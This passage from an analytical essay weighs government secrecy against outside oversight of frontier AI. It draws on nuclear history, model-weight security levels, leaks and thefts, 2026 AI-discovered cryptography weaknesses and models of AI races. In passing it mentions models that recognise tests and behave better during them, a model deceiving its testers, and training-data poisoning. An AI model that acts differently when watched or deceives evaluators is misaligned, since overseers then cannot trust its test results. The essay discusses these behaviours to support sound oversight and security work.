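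NASA studied the programme to find ways of making human space flight safer, and credited several internal checks. An important decision needs the agreement of the programme manager and every technical manager whose system it affects. Staff can reach the director quickly. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers must seek out opposing views. Auditors check the work against written requirements, and engineers use what they learn from each reactor in designing the next. One organisation is responsible for the reactors from design to maintenance, so a designer can't send a warning to the operators and leave them to deal with it.

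The programme is open to some outsiders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed its designs, and Congress has questioned its directors. Although the designs are secret, the Navy's reports on radioactive waste, workplace safety and radiation exposure are not, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), a separate federal body, thanked the Navy for them.

The Soviet navy was at least as secretive about its reactors as the US Navy, and had reactor accidents that killed sailors in 1961, 1968 and 1985. Differences in design, money and training make the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that the American checks mattered more than secrecy or openness. Those checks also lasted for decades in an organisation that could have hidden many of its mistakes.

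Much of the evidence comes from the Navy, and a Navy representative verified the information in NASA's account. Small failures could be missing from the public record. A large release of radiation would be harder to hide, because American submarines visit foreign ports where local authorities measure radiation.

It is also unclear how well the designs have stayed secret. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Navy engineer who had tried to sell reactor information to a foreign government but was dealing with an undercover agent. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can know whether someone else succeeded.

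An AI developer could copy many of the Navy's checks, but it would have two problems that the Navy does not. A model might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a reactor can't do. A reactor's crew also have good reason to report a fault because they live beside the reactor, while executives who are misusing a model have no such reason to report the misuse.

### The Manhattan Project

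Most members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing about the project. It cost about $2 billion, much of it hidden in the army's budget. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into war spending, began asking about one of the project's sites, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Stimson briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, when the project needed more money. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president.

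Soviet intelligence did much better. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American one. American counterintelligence agents missed him, yet an internal history written in 1944 said that prompt investigation had stopped spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017) quotes this history and describes the agents' undercover work, including one who spent more than two years as a hotel clerk.

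Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, and in 1995 the US government began publishing the decrypted Soviet telegrams that had exposed him and other spies. A page praising the counterintelligence agents stayed classified for about 70 years, the last part of that time by mistake.

Daniel Kokotajlo is therefore right that secrecy hid the bomb from Congress better than from Moscow. But the Soviet Union was then an ally, and the main enemy was Germany. As far as historians know, German intelligence never learned how far the project had got. Complete secrecy would also have had some value against the Soviet Union, since Fuchs and the other spies probably saved it a year or two of work.

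The project's scientists also had to judge whether a test might destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse more of them and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later compared the energy the fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out.

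The Manhattan Project scientists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and secrecy didn't stop them from raising the worst possible danger. But their written report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the first test, and it recommended more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor. No elected body had a chance to ask what level of risk the scientists thought acceptable.

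A similar group of experts was badly wrong about a later test. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute little. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose crew fell ill. The boat's return home made it impossible to keep the scale of the accident secret.

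Manhattan Project physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they understood most of the relevant physics. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting when a model will be misaligned, so outside experiments are more valuable to them than they would have been to those physicists.

### What can six cases show?

| Case | Who was kept out | What insiders missed or abused | Did the adversary learn? | How the truth came out |
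|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reactor | Foreign experts and independent reviewers; operators knew too little | A dangerous flaw in the control rods | It had little use for the secret | Foreign calculations and a Soviet admission |
| Telephone records | The public, most of Congress and opposing lawyers | A weak legal basis, broken court rules and poor results | Unknown, but a newspaper had reported part of it | A contractor's leak |
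| Clipper chip | Most cryptographers | A way around the government's access | No sign of it | A test by an outsider |
| Graphite | Germany, but also the French and British teams | Allies neglected graphite | Germany did not; the Soviet Union guessed that a project existed | A government report |
| Naval reactors | The public and foreign states | No known reactor accident | No theft proved in public | The Navy's own reports and outside reviews |
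| Manhattan Project | Nearly all of Congress | Soviet spies | The Soviet Union did; Germany apparently did not | A confession and decrypted telegrams |

These cases show that a secret programme can be safe if it has strong internal checks, that a warning can reach the right people without anyone acting on it, and that officials can hide a programme from legislators while a foreign state steals its secrets. Six cases can't show how often any of this happens, especially as these six are famous for the lessons people draw from them.

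The record leaves out failures that stayed secret and successes that nobody noticed. The accident report in *United States v. Reynolds* might have stayed hidden if an engineer's daughter hadn't happened to find it. And if a foreign engineer fails to build a weapon because one crucial number was never published, historians may have no event to study.

The known record can overstate or understate how often secret programmes do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 secret programmes do serious harm. If historians learn about half of the harmful programmes and a tenth of the others, they will see ten harmful programmes and eight harmless ones, a harm rate of 56%, and may conclude that secrecy usually does harm. If officials instead hide nine-tenths of the harmful programmes and publicise a quarter of the others, historians will see two harmful programmes and 20 harmless ones, a rate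 of 9%.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without secrecy, because open programmes have accidents too. The civilian reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, under a public regulator. American operators made far-reaching changes afterwards, but the IAEA notes that Soviet plants had not acted on the lessons by 1986. Openness may therefore do more to prevent later accidents than to prevent the first.

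The six cases are more informative about safety than about power. Only the telephone programme mainly concerned what a government could do to its own citizens, and investigators found no deliberate abuse in it. None of the cases involved a small group trying to use a secret technology to take control of a country.

### How much is classified unnecessarily?

Official estimates cover far more secrets than any set of case studies, but most are opinions. In 1970 a task force of experienced scientists at the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that the government could usefully cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. In 2004 Carol Haave, the Pentagon official responsible for information security, told a congressional hearing that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters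 of the classified terrorism intelligence he had read should not have been classified.

ISOO, the office that supervises the classification system, produced a better-documented figure in 2006. Agencies had been removing historical records from the open shelves of the National Archives, saying they were still classified. ISOO's reviewers examined a sample of 1,353 and found that 64% met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. But these were old records that had already been open to the public, so the percentages could differ for new secrets.

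The estimates also use different definitions of overclassification, which can mean that a document should be public or that officials marked it Top Secret when Secret would have been enough. They count documents without measuring their importance, so an agency could overclassify half of its files and still correctly classify the few that would help someone build a weapon.

Even so, officials with very different jobs all thought overclassification was a large problem. One likely reason for it is that officials can lose their careers for releasing a real secret but rarely suffer for classifying a harmless document. Excessive secrecy can also weaken security, because people who handle thousands of needless secrets may grow careless with the important ones. Nobody has published a comparable audit of the government's classified records on frontier AI.

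## How much security does secrecy buy?

A needlessly classified memo does little harm if it leaks, but some secrets about frontier AI are far more valuable. The best argument for keeping them is that nobody can undo a disclosure. A developer that withholds a finding today can publish it next year, but it can't take back model weights once a thief has copied them.

Someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards, and no auditor or safety team would see what the copy did. If the model was misaligned, the people running the copy would understand it less well than its developers do. If the thief was an authoritarian government, the theft would concentrate power. Good security therefore protects against both dangers that overseers worry about, misalignment and the concentration of power.

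### What would a thief gain?

In August 2025 AI Frontiers put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion. The training uses chips that the US tries to keep from rivals through export controls. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and needs only enough computers to run the model. But weights lose value as better models appear, so a state that wants to lead has to steal an internal model soon after its developer trains it. A model that can do AI research is worth more than others because the thief can use it to build the next model.

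An intruder might also prefer to change a model and leave it in place. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples to its training data. A corrupted model's successors might inherit the flaw if the developer used that model to help train them.

Training methods stay useful for longer than any one set of weights. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, a rival that is a year behind and steals the latest methods needs only a third as many chips for the same result, though it still needs those chips. Methods are also harder to guard, since an engineer who changes jobs remembers much of what they learned.

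Someone who learns only what a model can do gains much less. They learn that a goal is achievable and perhaps where to look, which helps them avoid some dead ends, but they still have to do the work of achieving it.

### The five security levels

The usual standard for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers each level should usually stop.

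| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Effort the attackers might make |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading spy agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
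| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's main recommendations are about access. It advises developers to keep copies of the weights in few places, cut the number of people who can reach them, watch for disloyal insiders and hire outsiders to try to steal them. RAND thought no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies.

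Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 describes the model's security as aligned with SL2. Google's safety framework from the same year recommended SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states.

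AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that outsiders couldn't say exactly which level each company had reached. Outsiders still can't, because even the best audits rely mostly on the company's own claims. VandeHei wrote in December 2026 that developers secure and police themselves.

According to AI Frontiers, competition is unlikely to fix this. SL5 would cost too much for any single company, and working on isolated networks would slow research and put off recruits. Some of the necessary work, such as repairing widely used open-source software, would help rivals just as much.

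### Thefts, leaks and copies

The public record contains several losses, though none in which investigators showed that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights:

- In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online. Meta released the next version openly.
- The hacker who entered OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 had no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the *New York Times* revealed the break-in more than a year later.
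- In January 2024 an early version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.
- Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software in 2022 and 2023 while setting up a business in China. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.
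- In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Anthropic blocked accounts and improved its detection.

In most of these cases, the leak came from someone authorized to use the material. Vetting staff and limiting access might have prevented some of these leaks, but withholding information from the public would not have. The Mistral case also points to a risk in the US review framework, which gives trusted partners early access to models, since a model can leak from any of them and each added partner increases that risk.

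Copying a model through its answers doesn't require its weights, so guarding the weights better would not have stopped the developers that Anthropic accused of doing this. A company can prevent such copying by not offering the model, which is a real security benefit of keeping a model internal. The company can get that benefit without hiding the model's existence or its test results.

OpenAI's silence about the 2023 break-in is harder to defend. The hacker already knew about it, and other developers had less reason to check their own systems for the same weakness because they didn't know.

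No theft by a state has been proven, but this is only slightly reassuring, since a good spy leaves no evidence. Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, judged in an April 2025 report that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights. Gladstone had unusual access to the AI companies but didn't identify a stolen model.

### Military-grade security

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) draws on the Gladstone report to argue that transparency is not enough. The essay, published on the defence website War on the Rocks, responds to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the law should require developers to publish their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Jason Ross Arnold's view is telling because he is a political scientist who has written books about the harms of government secrecy.

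Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it does nothing to stop a spy. According to the Gladstone report, an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and Chinese-made parts might let an intruder in. It also describes how hackers could work out the design of a small model just by measuring how much power its hardware uses. Arnold argues that the government can't wait for a theft before it acts, because secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months.

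He proposes rules that depend on how dangerous a model is. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to be transparent about safety but keep their weights and new algorithms secret. High-risk models would need government-audited data centres, security-cleared and continuously trained staff, and a new classification system that treated the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

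Most of this plan would add security without adding secrecy. A developer can guard its data centre, vet its workforce and still publish a safety case. The new classification system is different, because it could also keep out auditors who lack clearance. Arnold doesn't explain who would check the high-risk models for misalignment, or their owners for abuse of power. His comparison with nuclear facilities doesn't settle this, since civilian nuclear plants have both armed guards and outside inspectors.

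AI Frontiers raises the same concern about theft but argues that internal models need both protection and oversight. It proposes that the government require companies to report on their best internal models, including how they use and secure them, and that CAISI begin testing earlier in development. It compares developers to biological laboratories, which must follow safety rules for dangerous pathogens even if they sell nothing. It also acknowledges that some key staff might need clearances. This plan would give officials much more information, though it might not tell the public any more.

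### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

The best recent argument for secrecy comes from a discovery about encryption. Computers on the internet agree on secret keys and prove their identities using mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. Two common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on different problems. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Organisations had expected to have years to adopt them.

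VandeHei reports that in private conversations beginning in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

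Some such research was public. Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's Mythos model found and the company published in July. One was on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. By October, OpenAI's published mathematics was worrying leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Employees of the companies later posted vague hints on social media, which The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* compared to the clues in a murder mystery.

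OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, also told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography (The Information, *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*). The company reportedly warned that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet" (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*).

On 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected, the NSA and two other bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies backed the advice.

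None of these statements named the affected systems, but the NSA's guidance contained strong hints. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that the agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. By the next day, cryptographers had noticed that the list covered elliptic curves except for two of the larger ones. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) inferred a weakness in elliptic-curve systems. One unnamed source then told him that P-256, a widely used curve, was "broken".

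Bruce Schneier, a security expert, stressed that cryptographers call any system "broken" if it is weaker than it should be. The best publicly known way to attack a 256-bit curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new method took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, to use a hypothetical figure, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years instead of 11 trillion. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but bank accounts would not yet be at risk. This may explain how the companies could have found a real weakness without having "cracked" encryption.

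In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than previously planned.

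### What would earlier disclosure have changed?

Publishing the method would have been reckless. Attackers could have started improving it at once, while hospitals, banks and governments would have needed years to replace the systems it threatened. Most of these institutions would have gained nothing from the details, since the remedy is the same however the attack works. The details would have been more useful to outside cryptographers, who could have checked the mathematics and looked for related weaknesses.

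It is harder to judge whether the affected systems should have been named. Naming them would have shown hostile mathematicians where to look, but the NSA's guidance did much the same within a day. Defenders also got conflicting advice. In a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The NSA's list didn't single out RSA. An administrator who followed Prince's advice might spend months replacing RSA before getting to elliptic curves.

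In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) describes other drawbacks of secrecy. He writes that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms and seemed not to address the private findings at all. He understands that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. He fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration that knocks out important systems. Bitcoin plunged that week, and an official had to reassure people that they didn't "need to hoard food", as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*.

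A general warning in the summer, without names or methods, might have been the best option. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. If a hospital that needs two years to change its encryption had started in August instead of December, it would protect four more months of patient records from anyone recording them. President Trump had already issued an order in June to speed up the transition, but Segal, in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, suspects that many operators were putting it off because the threat seemed abstract, and news of an actual weakness would have made it more concrete.

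An early warning could also have backfired. Adam Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that many people misread the December statements as saying that current encryption was unsafe. A vaguer warning in August, before the NSA had guidance ready, might have caused more panic and less action. Segal sees the cooperation between the companies and the government as a good sign.

The secret probably wouldn't have lasted much longer, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could too. Schneier thinks OpenAI's restriction will help for "a few months", until open models catch up. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that testing cryptography strengthens it. The companies' joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.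 OpenAI endorsed that argument after telling its own researchers to stop, which is a little odd.

The episode therefore supports hiding a method for a limited time while defenders prepare. Whether months of complete silence were justified depends on when the companies made their discoveries and how soon useful guidance could have been ready. The companies are withholding the discovery dates, though publishing them would help an attacker very little.

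Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. There is no public evidence that it was. But the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have reasons to delay a warning. The government has a procedure for weighing such conflicts when it finds software flaws, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

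### When does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, offered a general answer in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He argues that the military saying "loose lips sink ships" and the computer-security saying "there is no security through obscurity" are each right in different conditions. Which one applies depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

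| | Disclosure helps defenders a little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **It helps attackers a lot** | Keep it secret, like a military plan | Share it with selected defenders |
| **It helps attackers a little** | Secrecy achieves little, since the facts are easy to find | Publish it, like open-source code |

Swire explains that hiding a defence is most useful when the defence usually stops the first attack, attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn, and defenders can change the defence before the next attack. A pit covered with leaves meets these conditions until someone falls in and warns the other attackers.

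Hiding how a public chatbot's filter works delays attackers only briefly. Millions of people can easily test a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, see at once whether they got through, and post their tricks online. Secrecy is much more useful for an alarm on the computers that store the model's weights, because a thief may get only one attempt and may not know what gave them away.

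Keeping test questions secret can also be useful, for a reason Swire did not consider. If a developer publishes its tests for deception, later models may learn about them in training and behave well only when they recognise a test. An overseer might sensibly keep the questions secret but publish the type of test, the results and who ran it.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, draw lessons for AI from the history of computer security. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. But relying on secrecy as the main defence is dangerous, because it can give the owner a false sense of security while leaving flaws for somebody else to find. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy stole the whole system apart from the key.

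Limits on how fast data can leave a company's network pass Kerckhoffs's test because they work even if the thief has read about them. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the company limits the connection to ten million bits a second, the copying takes more than 18 days, during which somebody may notice.

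Security researchers don't publish everything immediately, but their delayed disclosures still let others protect themselves and avoid the same mistake. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix what those people find. The comparison with AI is limited because a developer can repair a program after publishing a flaw in it, but can't repair a stolen copy of a model.

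### Which secrets are worth keeping?

Something can be secured without hiding the facts about it. Banks don't hide that they have vaults, and robbers gain little from an auditor's published report that the money is all there. Similarly, a developer can guard its model's weights closely while disclosing that the model exists, what it can do and how it behaved in tests.

The table applies Swire's questions to each kind of secret about a frontier model. Its entries are rough judgements, especially in the last column, because nobody outside the spy agencies knows how good they are at this.

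| Secret | What attackers gain from disclosure | What overseers gain | When a capable spy service would know anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very much: the whole model, permanently | Little beyond what supervised access would give them | Only after a successful theft |
| Training methods | Much, and useful for later models | Much if a problem began in training | Within months for the main ideas; longer for the details |
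| Capabilities and the model's existence | Some: a goal and a target | Very much | Within weeks or months, from staff gossip and hints |
| Dangerous outputs | Much for criminals, less for states with their own experts | Little beyond the fact that the model produced them | It may have the information already |
| Test results | Little from scores; much from an unrepaired way past a safeguard | Very much | Quickly for public models; within months for others |
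| Incidents | Little once the company has closed the hole | Very much | At once if it was responsible; otherwise within months |
| The safety case | Little without the details of alarms and filters | Very much | Within months |
| Early users | Some: a list of places to steal from | Much from the criteria and numbers; less from names | Within weeks, if partners talk |
| Rules for release | Almost nothing, apart from the exact test | Very much | Soon after several companies have read them |

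Keeping model weights secret is nearly the same as keeping them secure, and overseers hardly ever need to take away a copy. Training methods are a harder case because attackers and overseers both gain a lot from seeing them. Under Swire's model, they would be shared only with selected people.

A single decision about whether to classify a whole test report can go wrong. A report might contain a score for hacking ability, an account of the model deceiving its testers and a working method for bypassing the model's filters. Only the method would help a criminal much, and it would become less useful once the developer repaired the filters. If officials classify the whole report because of the method, the public also loses the account of the deception.

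Hiding a model's existence provides some security. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it told every spy service which company had a model unusually good at hacking. But those services had reason to target the leading developers anyway, and an announcement warns defenders to prepare. The advantage of hiding a model is greatest in the first weeks, before its users start to talk.

Secrecy adds the least security when it covers the rules for release. Several companies already know the details of the US government's framework, so a foreign spy could learn them from one careless employee at any of those companies.

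## Do the security gains outweigh the lost oversight?

Decisions about secrecy are easy for model weights and rules for release, but most are harder. A government that classifies a whole project makes all of them at once. Whether classification is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers some risks and raises others.

### The comparison in numbers

Secrecy pays if:

(fall in the risk of theft and misuse) × (harm of a theft) > (rise in undetected misalignment) × (its harm) + (rise in unchecked abuse) × (its harm)

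The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one theft causes 1 unit of harm, including harm from whatever the thief does with the model. If secrecy cuts the risk of theft from 40% to 25%, expected harm falls by 0.15 units.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, which would do 3 units of harm if nobody noticed, and a 5% chance that insiders abuse it, which would do 2 units. In the earlier example of the five oversight channels, overseers missed 17% of problems without secrecy and 70% when secrecy left one channel open. That increase of 53 percentage points adds 0.53 × (0.10 × 3 + 0.05 × 2), or about 0.21, units of expected harm, which is more than secrecy prevents.

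Now suppose the government gives clearances to a skilled, independent team that misses only 35% of problems. The harm from lost oversight falls to 0.18 × 0.40, or about 0.07, and the security gains outweigh it. With these numbers, secrecy is worthwhile as long as overseers miss fewer than about 55% of problems.

The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. Each row below changes one thing about the case in which overseers miss 70%.

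| Change | Gain | Cost | Does secrecy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.21 | No |
| A cleared team holds misses to 35% | 0.15 | 0.07 | Yes |
| The chance of misalignment is 5% | 0.15 | 0.13 | Barely |
| Commercial secrecy already causes 49% of problems to go unnoticed | 0.15 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Undetected misalignment does 10 units of harm | 0.15 | 0.58 | No |
| Secrecy itself cuts theft by only 3 points | 0.03 | 0.21 | No |

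The last row may be the most realistic, because guards, staff vetting and other measures that don't depend on secrecy could account for most of the fall in theft. If they account for 12 of the 15 points, secrecy accounts for only 3, which is too little to outweigh the lost oversight even with the cleared team.

Very little is known about any of these inputs. The experts consulted for RAND's report on model weights disagreed widely about how well security could prevent theft, according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay by a researcher at Apollo Research. Some thought that security designed to stop criminal syndicates would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top spy agency's highest-priority operation. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks misalignment is the most likely result of a secret AGI project, so he would put its probability far above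 10%. There is no record of past abuses that could be used to estimate a rate, and no one has published a comparison of how many problems cleared and open reviewers miss in the same model.

The size assigned to each harm depends partly on values. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI could kill everyone will assign that harm thousands of units, so almost any rise in missed problems will outweigh ordinary theft. But a theft could also make developers hurry, which could lead to a misaligned AI. The inequality leaves this out because it treats the chance of misalignment as fixed.

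### When knowing less about a rival is safer

Secrecy could change that chance by changing how developers race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which more information can make a race more dangerous. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
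- The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

A team can therefore catch up by taking less care. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. For two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

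| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. If skill matters a lot, a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too, which is uncommon. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both teams are strong. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. When the rivals are less hostile, a leader that sees it is well ahead can be careful, so openness can be safer than partial secrecy.

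Complete ignorance is safest in both rows. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's developers know much more about their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need to agree to slow down.

### What changes when luck matters

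In that model the highest score always wins, but in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) the weaker side can win by luck. If two states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.

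Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on how decisive the race is. When states publish their capabilities, those far apart in capability compete less, but those close together cut corners on safety. If the race is very decisive, the harm from cutting corners outweighs the benefit of reduced competition, so secrecy is safer. Otherwise openness is safer, because cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. With one set of values for enmity and the range of capabilities, secrecy became safer once decisiveness (m) exceeded about 6.

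Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the rush. In the space race, however, openness sped up the competition. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 pushed the United States to put up its own satellite within four months.

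These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test it. The missile race involved a bluff as well as secrecy, so secrecy alone might have caused less alarm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for the idea that laggards take risks, though players in an experiment have much less at stake than governments.

Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states in their model can't choose to disclose information, spy or make agreements, and that decisiveness stays the same throughout the race. Decisiveness seems to have risen during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. If AI development follows the same course, hiding capabilities from rivals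 becomes safer near the end of the race, when hidden misalignment would also do the most damage.

Neither model includes overseers such as auditors, legislatures or newspapers. Both concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, which differs from what overseers know about a developer. A company could give auditors evidence that its model deceived testers without telling a rival how capable the model is. If foreign spies already know the capabilities, the race is one with public information, even if developers try to hide them.

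### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote them and ask why such coordination is hard. In their model, two firms improve a technology that becomes more profitable and more dangerous, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm carries on. Once the risk exceeds the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

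If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by that point, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will notice and follow. If detection is slow, the firm that stops loses ground in the meantime, and it can become rational for both to continue forever, in which case disaster is certain in the model. When firms detect a stop quickly enough, they go too far by an amount that is, on average, at most roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

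A little transparency can be worse than none. If each firm suspects that the other might never stop, somewhat faster monitoring can tempt both to keep going until they have proof that the other has stopped. The problem disappears if monitoring is faster still.

The model assumes that firms know the risk and that stopping is permanent, and neither is true of AI developers. But it does show that rivals need to know whether a developer has stopped training larger models. A developer could reveal this at fairly little risk, because it can show that it has stopped without revealing how it trains its models. Keeping this secret would intensify a race even in cases where secrecy about capabilities eased it. Racing may also cause secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, and make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

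### Would a protected lead make AI safer?

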